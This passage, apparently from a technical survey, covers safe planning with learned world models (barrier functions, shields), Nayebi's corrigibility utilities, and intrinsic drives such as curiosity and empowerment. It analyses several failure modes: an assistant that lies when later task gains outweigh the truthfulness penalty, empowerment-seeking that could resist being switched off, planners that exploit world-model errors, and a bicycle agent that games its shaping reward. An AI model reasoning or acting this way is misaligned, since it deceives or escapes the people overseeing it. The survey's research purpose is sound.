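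Such a constraint still permits crossings, up to two on average when D = 2. Setting D to 0 would forbid every crossing with any chance of meeting someone, and the robot might never leave its bay. Planners therefore often use a *hard constraint* instead, accepting a plan only if every state the world model predicts for it satisfies the rule, however much a rejected plan would save.

### Barrier functions

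A constraint that only forbids collisions can come too late. A robot moving at full speed ten centimetres from a person has not broken the rule yet, but no available action will keep it from doing so. A *barrier function* h(s) deals with this by measuring how far the agent is from breaking the rule. It is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and each step must satisfy

h(s') ≥ (1 − α)h(s)

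where α is between 0 and 1. If h is the distance to the nearest person and α = 0.05, a robot 2 metres away may come no closer than 1.9 metres in the next step and 1.805 in the one after. It can halve the distance in about 14 steps but can never bring it to zero. The argument needs some action to satisfy the condition in every state the robot reaches. For a heavy robot that brakes slowly, h has to depend on speed as well as distance.

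*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, November 2026) builds a barrier condition into a planner with a JEPA world model. Planners that sample action sequences use a constraint only to reject or rank sequences already drawn, and fewer of those sequences are safe as the safe region shrinks or the plan gets longer. Younger's planner uses the slope of the constraint to direct the search. It takes a starting plan from a small sampling planner and replaces the learned networks with straight-line approximations around that plan, which gives a problem that standard software can solve exactly. The planner then runs the solution through the real networks, keeps it if it is an improvement, and repeats up to 40 times. Younger kept the networks smooth and limited how fast their outputs could change so that the approximations would stay accurate.

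The barrier function was a network trained on logged data to estimate the distance to the nearest hazard, minus a safety buffer. Younger tested the planner on two simulated navigation tasks in which an episode ended at the first violation. The main comparison ran 240 episodes per planner, and Younger's planner broke the rules in 21% of them. Two sampling planners had the same computing time and drew 128 times as many sequences as the small planner that supplied the starting plan. Each broke the rules in 25% of episodes. The difference could be due to chance, and it disappeared when Younger averaged over all six world models with the same planning horizon. Without the sampled starting plan, the new method failed in 58% of episodes.

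On the easier task, widening the buffer from 0 to 0.5 metres cut violations from 57% to 7%. On the harder task, which had more obstacles, violations fell from 37% with no buffer to 13% at 0.1 and 0.2 metres, but rose to 43% at 0.5 metres. With the widest buffer, the planner often found no nearby plan that met the condition.

Younger lets a plan break the barrier condition and incur a penalty, so that each approximate problem has a solution. When the planner cannot meet the condition, the constraint therefore becomes a penalty again, and the robot carries out the best plan it has. This explains most of the failures, since between 93% and 98% of each planner's violations followed a plan that had already failed the condition in the model. With a buffer of at least 0.1 metres, a violation followed soon after 0.04% of the plans that met the condition and 3% of those that did not. The learned barrier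 therefore gave good warning of violations, but the robot had no fallback when a plan failed the condition.

### Shields and backup plans

A *shield* is a program that checks each proposed action or plan and replaces it with a safe alternative if it fails. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, describes a planner of this kind. The planner had to park a simulated vehicle using overhead images. The vehicle had to avoid collisions and stay inside the work area, and a tractor with a trailer also had to avoid jackknifing.

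The system uses a frozen JEPA world model, but it checks the rules with ordinary geometry rather than on the model's internal representations. One added network turns the predicted representations into movements in metres and degrees, and another marks the unsafe areas in the current image. The planner can then compare the vehicle's predicted position with those areas.

To allow for prediction errors, Kim and colleagues used *conformal prediction*, a method that sets an error margin from past errors. They ran the predictor on 1,000 recorded trajectories that it had not trained on and noted the largest scaled error in each. They used the 951st smallest of these 1,000 errors as the margin. If the next trajectory comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its largest error has at least a 95% chance of falling within the margin. The margin forms a tube around the predicted path, and the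 planner accepts a plan only if every position in the tube is safe.

The shield also requires a backup plan that brings the vehicle to a stop. It adds a backup after the first step of a proposed plan and checks the whole sequence. If the sequence passes, the shield tries the first two steps followed by a stop, then the first three, and so on. When a sequence fails, the shield returns to the last one that passed. The vehicle therefore always has an alternative to an unsafe plan, provided that it had a valid backup at the start.

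Kim and colleagues tested each version on 96 parking problems per setting. The table shows how often the vehicle parked without breaking a rule.

| Planner | Car | Tractor and trailer | Car, photorealistic scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on predicted clearance | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |
| Positions in metres, no shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| Shield without an error margin | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
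| Full JEPA-Shield | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |

The full system broke no rule in any of its 288 trials. The planner in the first row, which added a large penalty whenever a network predicted too little clearance, broke a rule in 36.5%, 41.7% and 12.5% of its trials. This planner also lacked the predictions in metres, so the penalty alone does not explain the gap. The lower rows are a fairer test. With the tractor and trailer, removing the shield raised the share of unsafe trials from zero to 34.4%. Removing only the error margin caused some unsafe trials in both settings with simple graphics.

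Zero violations in 288 trials is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%. The formal guarantee is weaker than this result. It gives at least a 95% probability that a single plan, carried out without replanning, will obey the rules at points 0.2 seconds apart. But the vehicle replans every 0.2 seconds, so a 25-second manoeuvre involves about 125 plans, and the guarantee does not cover them jointly.

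The theorem also assumes that the obstacles stay where they are and that the map shows every unsafe area, since the margin covers only errors in predicted motion. The chosen plan must also resemble the recorded ones statistically. This is doubtful because the recorded plans came from experts and controllers, while the planner searches hundreds of candidates for the one with the lowest predicted cost. Such a search tends to favour plans whose prediction errors make them look better than they are. Kim and colleagues state this condition, and their trials suggest that the system can work well even where the theorem may not apply.

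### Ranked objectives

A ranking compares options by the first objective and uses the second only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before it considers the second. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies this idea to *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Under conditions from a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, a corrigible agent shuts down when asked, neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown, builds only agents that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursues its task.

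Nayebi's basic model is a game with one round. An assistant has an action in mind and can take it at once, which disables the off-switch. It can also wait for a human to approve or refuse, or shut itself down. It may send the human a message as well. Five utilities, which are rewards in the terms used here, score what happens:

| Rank | Utility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or shutting down |
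| 2 | Access to the switch | Minus any change in the probability that the switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | 1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of auxiliary measures |
| 5 | Task | Between −B and B |

The fourth utility is Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation, adapted for an agent that cannot observe the whole state.

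Although Nayebi calls the order lexicographic, the assistant actually maximizes a weighted sum. The weights α₁ to α₅ have to decrease and to satisfy three further conditions:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/m

where m is the smallest impact, other than zero, that an action can have. With B = 1 and m = 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are sufficient. Waiting instead of acting raises the first term by 14. The most the assistant can lose on the other terms is 8 for truthfulness, 3 for impact and 2 for the task, which makes 13. It therefore waits, whatever the task offers. Similar comparisons show that it tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum, and it pursues the task only within those limits.

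As with the warehouse robot's penalty of 21, a weighted sum can act as a ranking if the task's value has a known maximum and every violation carries at least a known minimum penalty. The second requirement is harder to meet for impact, which can be very small. If m is 0.01, α₄ must be more than 200 times α₅. In the 2026 workshop version, Nayebi suggests rounding impacts up to a fixed step or ignoring those below a threshold.

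A second theorem allows for learned utilities. Suppose the assistant's estimate of its total utility is never off by more than 0.01, and its choices fall short of the best possible total by at most 0.01. With the weights above, the probability that it acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact is then at most 12%. The first condition limits the error in every situation, including out-of-distribution ones, so a network with a small average error may not meet it.

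Corrigibility does not make an assistant useful. In Nayebi's example, an action is worse than shutting down, but the human approves everything. The assistant waits, tells the truth, receives approval and does harm. To show that people benefit on balance, Nayebi has to assume that the human refuses any action with a lower expected value than shutting down.

### Ranking over many steps

The ranking is much less reliable over many rounds, because small gains can add up. With the same weights and γ = 0.9, a lie carries an immediate penalty of 8. If the lie raises the task utility from −1 to 1 in each of the next ten rounds, the discounted gain is 11.7, so the assistant lies. Larger gaps between the weights would prevent this lie. But no choice of weights would stop an assistant from breaking a rule once to avoid breaking it many times later, because the violations all have the same weight.

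Nayebi's theorem for many rounds excludes such cases by requiring the loss from a violation now to exceed anything the agent could gain later. According to his appendix, suitable weights exist only when the discount factor γ is below 1/2, or below 1/3 if the impact condition is also to hold, and designers would otherwise have to clip the rewards. In fact, γ must be below 1/9, because the third safety margin is less than α₄ while the four safety weights add up to more than 4α₄. An agent with such a low discount factor hardly plans ahead. The theorem's upper bound on the probability of failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.1, five rounds multiply it by about 11,000.

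A reader commenting on Nayebi's summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, raised a different problem, which affects strict rankings. An uncertain agent almost never finds two options exactly tied on its first objective, so in practice it considers only that objective. Suppose one route has a collision probability of 0.010000 and takes two minutes, and another has a probability of 0.009999 and takes two hours. A robot that ranks safety strictly above time takes the second route. Treating small differences as ties would help, but the designers would have to choose how small a difference counts as a tie, much as they choose the limit in a constraint.

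Nayebi replied that the four safety utilities are tests of the current step, which the assistant can pass without predicting the future. The reader agreed that the formalism achieves its aim but thought it would be hard to build an AI that is short-sighted about safety in the right way. Nayebi's reply is convincing for deference, because the assistant can always wait, but it assumes that the task utility, which does depend on the future, can never lead the assistant to fail a safety test. The lie in the example above shows that it can when the assistant maximizes a discounted sum. The assistant would avoid this problem if it applied the four tests first and considered the task only among the moves that passed, but the tests would then be hard constraints.

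The 2025 version calls the framework implementable, while the workshop version adds that it is not a ready-to-use solution for current language models. Max Harms, who awards prizes for corrigibility research, considered none of the past year's publications a huge leap in understanding corrigibility. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (2026), he called a different proposal, by Rubi Hudson, perhaps the clearest advance.

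### Do guardrails hold by construction?

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". His planner applies fixed guardrail costs to every state it predicts and looks for actions that minimize these costs together with the task cost. If it minimizes their sum, the guardrails are only penalties. The claim of safety by design is more plausible if the guardrails are hard constraints, because the planner then cannot choose a plan that it predicts will break a rule, regardless of its training or task. A language model that has learned to refuse certain requests does not offer this assurance.

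But a hard constraint, just like a fixed collision cost, applies only to what the world model predicts. Suppose that on 2% of trips, someone is in the aisle and the model fails to predict it. The robot then breaks the rule on those trips, even though every plan satisfied the constraint. Younger likewise writes that his own planner "enforces safety in the learned model rather than in the environment".

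A search over many plans can make this worse. Suppose the robot can choose among ten aisles, each with a person in it, and the model has an independent 2% chance of missing each person. The chance that at least one aisle looks empty is then 18%, and if one does, the robot will take it. Younger warns that optimizers seek out inputs for which a learned model wrongly predicts high returns or complete safety.

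Inspecting the finished agent does not fully solve the problem either. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. Such a program could also determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop, which is known to be impossible. He argues that an efficient check is possible over a fixed number of steps. But a check that relies on sample runs can easily miss rare violations. If a violation happens in one run in a million, a thousand test runs will probably not include it.

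The best reply to these objections is to make the constraint allow for the model's errors. JEPA-Shield does this with its error margin and its backup plan. LeCun's lecture also mentions planning for the worst case among the futures the model considers plausible. The warehouse robot could treat any space its sensors cannot see as occupied. These measures don't make violations impossible, but they can make them rare and let the designers estimate how rare. The drawback is that the robot will make some trips more slowly and refuse some shortcuts.

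This works well for distances because engineers can measure them. Kim and colleagues could set their margin because the simulator had recorded where the vehicle went. But if the rule is that an assistant must not deceive a customer, no instrument records the true amount of deception in a conversation. The designers could ask people to label 1,000 conversations, then calibrate a network against the labels, but the resulting margin would cover only the network's disagreement with the labellers and not the deceptions that fooled the labellers too, which may be the most harmful ones.

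The other safeguards are also much less effective for conversational assistants. A barrier can slow a robot down in time because the robot approaches a person gradually, but an honest conversation can turn deceptive in a single sentence. Stopping usually makes a car in a car park safe, whereas an assistant that stops halfway through explaining how to treat an overdose may do more harm than one that continues.

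In his proof, Nayebi avoids the measurement problem for the truthfulness utility by restricting messages to a small formal language, where each statement is either true or false of the current state and what the assistant has observed. For real language models, he suggests checking factual accuracy against retrieved documents, but a statement can pass that check and still mislead. He relies on the low-impact utility to block misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes, so a misleading statement would pass both tests if the auxiliary measures did not register its effects.

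## Curiosity, control and bodily needs as built-in drives

Penalties and constraints restrict how an agent pursues a task, but they give it no reason to act when it has no task. A delivery robot whose only fixed costs were for collisions and wasted energy would do best to stay in its depot. Researchers have therefore proposed built-in rewards for learning about the world, having control over it and keeping the body in good condition. Each reward could be a term in a fixed cost if its sign were reversed.

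### From prediction error to learning progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes two versions of artificial curiosity that he developed in 1990 and 1991. The 1990 version rewarded an agent in proportion to its world model's prediction error, on the assumption that the model would improve wherever its error was large. But the error can also be large because of noise, which the model cannot learn to predict. The 1991 version therefore rewarded improvement in the model's predictions.

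Suppose the delivery robot can watch either an unfamiliar lift or a television showing static. Its prediction error for the lift starts at 8 and halves with each visit, while its error for the static stays at 5.

| Visit | Error, lift | Error, television | Improvement, lift | Improvement, television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

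If the reward is the error, the robot visits the lift once and then watches television forever, because the television's error of 5 is now higher than the lift's 4. If the reward is the improvement, the robot returns to the lift until it has little left to learn there, and it ignores the television. It would also ignore a dark room, where its predictions are already perfect.

Improvement is harder to measure in practice than in the table, because the error for static varies by chance. It might be 7 at one glance and 3 at the next, which looks like an improvement of 4. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reduce this problem with a second network that learns the average error the previous version of the world model made in each situation. The reward is the logarithm of that average minus the logarithm of the current model's error. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the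 reward is zero if and only if the model has learned nothing. Their theorem sets only a minimum for the reward, so a less informative experience could still earn more than a more informative one, although they call the reward a monotone indicator of how much the model has learned.

Researchers tested several curiosity rules on a simulated car in a valley. They counted how many of 100 regions the car visited, each covering a range of positions and speeds. In a noisy version of the task, an extra action froze the car and returned random readings.

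| Reward | Regions visited, no noise | Regions visited, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several world models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error on learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress was the most robust to noise, but it explored less than the other two without noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain because each figure averages only five runs and the standard deviation for learning progress was 14.6 percentage points.

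### Curiosity in games

Measuring learning progress took a lot of computation, so many later systems went back to prediction error. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments with prediction error as their only reward. The best version outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games without ever receiving the game score. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, each brick removed made the pattern less familiar, so curiosity led the agent to score points. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers lay out their games so that novelty leads players towards the goal. If so, curiosity may be less useful in environments that nobody designed for exploration.

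They also built the television problem into a maze with nine rooms. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while a curious agent usually did. Adding a television and an action that changed the channel at random slowed learning drastically, although some runs eventually succeeded.

A second paper, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), changed what the agent has to predict. One network has random weights that never change, and another learns to reproduce its output for each image the agent sees. The reward is the second network's error, which tends to be high for images unlike those it has trained on. The first network always gives the same output for a given image, so chance cannot make that output unpredictable.

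The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. An agent with the new bonus scored 8,152 on average, compared with 2,497 for an agent without a bonus and 4,753 for the average human player. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next state scored 400. It kept moving back and forth between two rooms because the game sometimes repeated an action at random, so the agent could not predict which side of the doorway it would end up on.

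Predicting a fixed network's output does not fully solve the problem of noise, because a stream of random images can stay unfamiliar for a long time. In Hou and colleagues' valley test, noise reduced this method's coverage from 45.5% to 28.0%. Curiosity can also attract an agent to danger. Once the agent in Montezuma's Revenge had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stayed novel because they were hard to reach, so the agent rarely experienced them.

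### Control over future states

*Empowerment* is a reward for being in a state with many options. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, introduced it in 2005 with this definition:

E(s) = max I(A; S′)

Here A is a sequence of n actions starting in state s, and S′ is what the agent senses afterwards. I is their *mutual information*, the average number of bits of information that S′ provides about A. The maximum is over all probability distributions for choosing the sequence. An agent needs a world model to compute empowerment, but it doesn't need a task. If the result of every sequence is certain, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different states the agent can reach in n steps.

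Suppose a maze consists of a central square and four corridors, each two squares long. In each step, the robot can move one square or stay where it is. The table gives its empowerment for n = 2.

| Starting square | Squares within reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Middle of a corridor | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Dead end | 3 | 1.58 bits |

A robot that maximizes empowerment goes to the centre and stays there. Klyubin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a maze of 10 × 10 squares. Depending on where the agent started, its five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which means it could reach between 11 and 46 squares. In an open grid, it could reach 61.

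When actions are unreliable, measuring empowerment takes more than counting the states an agent can reach. If a robot has two buttons and each always lights its own lamp, its empowerment is 1 bit. If each button lights the wrong lamp 10% of the time, empowerment falls to 0.53 bits, and at 50% it falls to zero. A television showing static adds nothing to empowerment because the robot cannot control the picture.

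Empowerment also depends on what the agent senses. In another experiment, Klyubin and colleagues put a movable box in the open grid. Near the box, five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could also choose where the box ended up. When they removed the box's position from the agent's sensor, the box made no difference to empowerment. Designers can therefore decide what the agent will try to control by choosing what it senses. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a matrix that selects the relevant parts of the state.

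Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe the measure as a complement to curiosity. An agent that maximizes empowerment has no reason to explore if it already has many options, but it does have a reason to avoid death, because a dead agent has zero empowerment. The same reasoning could lead it to resist human control by avoiding being switched off. The curious agents in the 54 environments had no built-in aversion to death. They avoided losing a game only because losing took them back to the beginning, which they already knew well.

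Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, combine empowerment with a task. Their agent maximizes its options, but only among ways of choosing actions whose average task value meets a set minimum. Suppose a robot can reach four places with task values of 10, 8, 4 and 2, where higher is better. Choosing equally among them gives 2 bits of empowerment and an average value of 6. If the minimum is 8, the robot has to favour the better places, and its empowerment falls to 1.69 bits. If the minimum is 10, the robot can choose only the best place, so its empowerment is zero. Here the built-in drive is the objective and the task constrains it, whereas a guardrail constrains the pursuit of the task.

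### Bodily needs

Animals keep variables such as body temperature and blood sugar close to a *set point*, a process called homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive a reward from it. If hᵢ is the level of variable i and hᵢ* is its set point, the body's overall distance from its set points is

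D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

and the reward for an outcome, such as eating, is D before the outcome minus D after it. The exponents n and m determine how quickly large deviations become more serious than small ones.

Suppose an animal has one bodily variable and a meal raises it by 2 units. D is the square of the deficit when n = 4 and m = 2, and the deficit itself when n = m = 1.

| Deficit before the meal | Reward if D is the square | Reward if D is the deficit |
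|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | −4 | −2 |

With the squared version, a meal is worth less to an animal that is less hungry, and a meal at the set point is unpleasant. With the other version, the meal keeps its full value until the animal reaches the set point. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1 to get the first pattern, which is more realistic.

With this choice, one need also reduces the value of satisfying another. At a food deficit of 4, the meal is worth 12 if the animal isn't thirsty. If the animal also has a water deficit of 6, the meal lowers D only from 39.4 to 36.2, so it is worth about 3. A weighted sum of separate costs for hunger and thirst would not have this effect unless the weights changed.

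Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximizing this reward is equivalent to keeping the body close to its set points, provided that the agent discounts the future. The reason is clearest when the rewards are added up step by step:

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

When γ is below 1, a higher total reward means a lower discounted sum of distances. Without discounting, the rewards over a fixed period add up to the first distance minus the last, whatever happens in between. A robot that let its battery run almost flat and recharged at the last minute would earn as much as one that kept it charged.

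In their simulations, an agent started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit up or down in each trial. At first, it did not know the value of either action. Over a million trials, it never went more than 40 units from the set point. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals can learn to avoid extreme states without experiencing them. But among 100,000 agents simulated for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units, so at least one would have died if a deviation of 50 were fatal.

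The theory also accounts for animals that act before a need arises. In one experiment, animals received a cue before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the animals received the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. A fixed reward for staying near the set point can produce this behaviour if the agent learns what the cue predicts.

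An animal has to estimate how much a meal will help before it has digested it, and Keramati and Gutkin propose that it uses taste to do so. Their model reproduces the result of an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach. The model could also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes nutritious but has no calories. A robot's fixed cost would have a similar weakness if the robot estimated its battery charge from a faulty gauge.

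A reward that depends on need can also help artificial agents. In *Hedonic Value*, Cos, Cañamero and colleagues simulated an agent that had to maintain its nutrition and stamina. The agent learned faster and behaved more stably when the reward for eating or resting depended on its internal state.

### Fixed rules with changing rewards

The output of all these rules can change while the rules stay fixed. A homeostatic cost depends on the state of the body, so a battery at 40% has the same cost today as in a year. Empowerment also depends on the world model, so if the robot learns that it can open a door, its empowerment near the door rises and stays higher. A curiosity reward falls as the agent learns from the experience that earned it. The lift in the earlier example is worth 4 on the first visit and 0.03 on the eighth.

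This makes curiosity hard for a critic to predict, because by the time the critic has learned that the lift is rewarding, most of the reward has gone. Burda and colleagues trained one value function for curiosity and another for the game score, then added them. Separate functions can have different discount factors (γ). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 for the score greatly improved performance, but raising it for curiosity as well made performance worse. Separating the two functions brought no benefit when both used the same discount factor and counted rewards only up to the end of a game.

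Burda and colleagues also divided the bonus by a running estimate of how much the total bonus varied, to keep its scale consistent. The same prediction error could therefore produce different bonuses at different times, so curiosity's strength relative to the task reward can change even when its weight is fixed.

Schmidhuber argues for building curiosity into an agent. If curiosity is useful, a sufficiently general learner could discover this for itself, but doing so could take an enormous amount of computation when external rewards are rare. His argument assumes that a better understanding of the world can only help the agent, and he acknowledges that it leaves out the possibility that curiosity could harm the agent.

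### The price of learning

A reward for learning progress alone would justify any amount of effort for a small gain in knowledge. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, proposes subtracting the costs of learning. In this research agenda, the agent maximizes the discounted sum of

r − λ_O·C_O − λ_E·C_E − λ_C·C_C − λ_M·C_M

where r is learning progress and the four costs are for processing observations, acting, computing and maintaining memory. The designers choose the weights λ. To measure r, the agent compares its world model before and after an update, using the observations that followed the update. An update that merely memorized past noise would therefore earn nothing on average.

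Suppose a trip to a new street improves the robot's predictions by 6, while the weighted costs are 1 for the camera, 2 for driving, 1 for computing and 0.5 for memory. The trip is worthwhile because its net reward is 1.5. If a second trip would improve the predictions by only 3, its net reward would be −1.5, and the robot would do better to stay in its depot. But the formula has no term for damage to other things, so if the robot broke a vase to learn how it shatters, the only costs subtracted would be for the resources it used.

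Csaky predicts that agents with this objective will spend resources on better sensors and more effective actions when these improve long-term learning. He also predicts that learning progress and useful control will usually increase together, though not in every environment. An agent that became better at predicting key tasks without gaining control over them would be evidence against this second prediction, which is plausible for a robot learning to use a lift but less so for one learning to predict the weather, which it can't control.

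### A simulated zebrafish

Zebrafish larvae are useful for testing theories of intrinsic motivation because researchers cannot easily train them to do tasks for a reward. In one experiment, researchers held a larva's head still above a moving pattern that simulated a current. When they disconnected the pattern from the fish's tail movements, swimming no longer had any visible effect. The fish swam in bursts, gave up for a while and then tried again.

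In April 2026, Reece Keller of Carnegie Mellon University presented a model of this behaviour. Hadi describes it in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*. A simulated fish first swims freely and learns a world model of its natural environment. Keller then freezes this model, and during the experiment the fish learns a second model of its new surroundings. The fish computes x, a measure of how prediction errors in the new surroundings differ from what the frozen model would lead it to expect. Its reward is |x − x̄|, where x̄ is a running average of x.

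This can lead the fish to switch between swimming and resting. Suppose x is 5 when the fish swims without moving and 2 when it rests, and the average starts at 2 and moves halfway towards x after each step. If the fish swims for three steps, its rewards are 3, 1.5 and 0.75. If it then rests, x falls to 2 while the average is about 4.6, so the reward rises to about 2.6. The reward for resting soon shrinks too, and the fish starts swimming again.

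Keller compared this rule with prediction error, disagreement, learning progress, random network distillation and a reward for random behaviour. Agents with the other rules settled into a constant pattern, such as swimming at full power or staying passive, and only Keller's agent alternated as the real fish did.

The agent's internal activity also matched whole-brain recordings from zebrafish, although Keller had not trained it on any neural data. For each recorded neuron, he found the most closely correlated unit in the model. The model matched the fish as well as different fish matched each other. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two patterns accounted for nearly all the brain activity during the experiment. An agent rewarded for prediction error explained about 60% of the variation in neural activity even though it behaved nothing like the fish. Matching both behaviour and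 brain activity is more convincing than matching either alone.

Keller's rule also shows that a fixed cost can include a learned part. The first world model was learned in training, but it stays fixed while the agent uses it to compute rewards.

### What LeCun's list leaves open

The bodily needs on LeCun's list of drives, such as a charged battery, fit his design easily. He adds up the discomfort of each state in a plan, whereas Keramati and Gutkin reward a reduction in discomfort. Under discounting, both favour the same behaviour. LeCun's planner generally doesn't discount, so it has to add up discomfort rather than reward its reduction. He doesn't specify the set points or how steeply the cost should rise away from them. He also adds the drives together, so any effect of hunger on the value of satisfying another need would have to come from the configurator.

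He includes curiosity to give the world model more varied training data but does not specify a formula. This gap matters because the formula can determine whether an agent explores a maze or watches television. Learning progress does not fit a cost function that takes only a state as input, because measuring it also requires comparing two versions of the world model. Prediction error cannot be calculated during planning, because the planned states are the world model's own predictions and there is nothing to compare them with until the agent acts.

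An agent can avoid this problem by being rewarded for disagreement among several world models. If one model predicts that a door leads to a corridor, another a cupboard and a third a staircase, the agent can tell before opening the door that it has something to learn. As the models learn about a source of noise, their predictions converge on the same average, so the reward disappears. But the agent has to train and run several models.

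Santana, Costa and Colombini (2023), in *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning*, based the structure of a curious agent partly on LeCun's paper and tested it on 18 Atari games. They used prediction error as the reward, which the agent received only after seeing the result of each action, so the tests do not show how curiosity would work inside LeCun's planner.

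LeCun also suggests a drive to take actions with an observable impact. This resembles empowerment, but empowerment measures what an agent could do, so a robot standing still at a crossroads can have high empowerment. A robot rewarded for observable impact would have to keep changing things, for example by knocking over a bicycle.

Finally, he does not say how much weight curiosity should have relative to the other drives. If the drives are added together, enough novelty could outweigh the expected cost of damage and lead a robot to approach a dangerous machine, much as the agent in Montezuma's Revenge kept jumping over the skull.

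## Choosing the built-in reward: shaping, evolution and optimisation

Evolution set the built-in rewards of animals by trial and error. A program can search for an artificial agent's rewards in a similar way, so designers do not have to guess how much weight to give curiosity or hunger. The search requires a measure of success that is separate from the reward, such as the number of parcels delivered. The reward that leads an agent to the highest score on this measure often differs from the measure itself.

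### Inherited goals in a simulated world

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman let evolution choose the reward in a simulated world of plants, predators and hiding places. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes the design. Each agent has two neural networks. The evaluation network scores how good the agent's situation is, and its weights stay fixed from birth. The action network chooses the next move, and it learns. The reward for each move is the new evaluation minus the previous one. If the evaluation is 0.3 two squares from a plant and 0.5 next to it, a step towards the plant gives a reward of 0.2, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat it.

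Agents inherited the evaluation network and the starting weights of the action network, with random mutations, but not what their parents had learned. Ackley and Littman wrote no formula for fitness. Agents that ate enough and escaped predators could reproduce, so evaluation networks that led agents to learn useful behaviour tended to spread.

They compared how long populations lasted before dying out. Populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest, those with learning alone came close behind, and those with evolution alone did much worse. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) point out in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* that the original study included no statistical tests and left out settings such as the learning rate. They rebuilt the simulation and ran each version 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps.

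| Population | Average survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Neither, with fixed networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The ranking was the same as in 1991, but adding evolution to learning raised average survival by only 61 steps, and evolution without learning did worse than random movement. Evolution had not selected the evaluation networks in the learning-only populations, so this is better evidence for learning than for evolution's ability to find good goals. The runs were also short, so evolution had little time to work. Replacing the neural networks with short lists of if-then rules helped more than evolution did, raising average survival to 1,277 steps.

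Inherited goals can also decay. In the original experiment, the genes for evaluating nearby food stayed much the same across early generations, while the genes for the first actions varied. Later the pattern reversed. By then, agents were born with a tendency to approach food and no longer had to learn it, so mutations in the evaluation genes did less harm. Mitchell and Forrest describe this as a version of the *Baldwin effect*, in which a learned behaviour gradually becomes innate, but add that nobody had fully analysed it.

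A badly chosen reward can make learning work against evolution. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), in *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, simulated agents that decided when to mate. When the agents learned from a reward based on energy, they lost interest in mating. Energy is a reasonable measure of an agent's health, but a lineage dies out if its agents never mate. A built-in reward for mating fixed the problem.

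### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add rewards for progress because the reward for finishing a task comes too rarely to learn from, but an agent can collect these added rewards without finishing the task. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, recall a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to steer a bicycle and received a reward for moving closer to its goal. It circled the goal indefinitely, collecting the reward on each approach.

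In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a kind of bonus that avoids this, called *potential-based shaping*. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, known as the potential, and adds this to the reward for each step from s to s':

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The agent earns the bonus when it moves to a state with a higher potential and has to pay it back when it returns. Adding up the discounted bonuses along any path gives

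total bonus = [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

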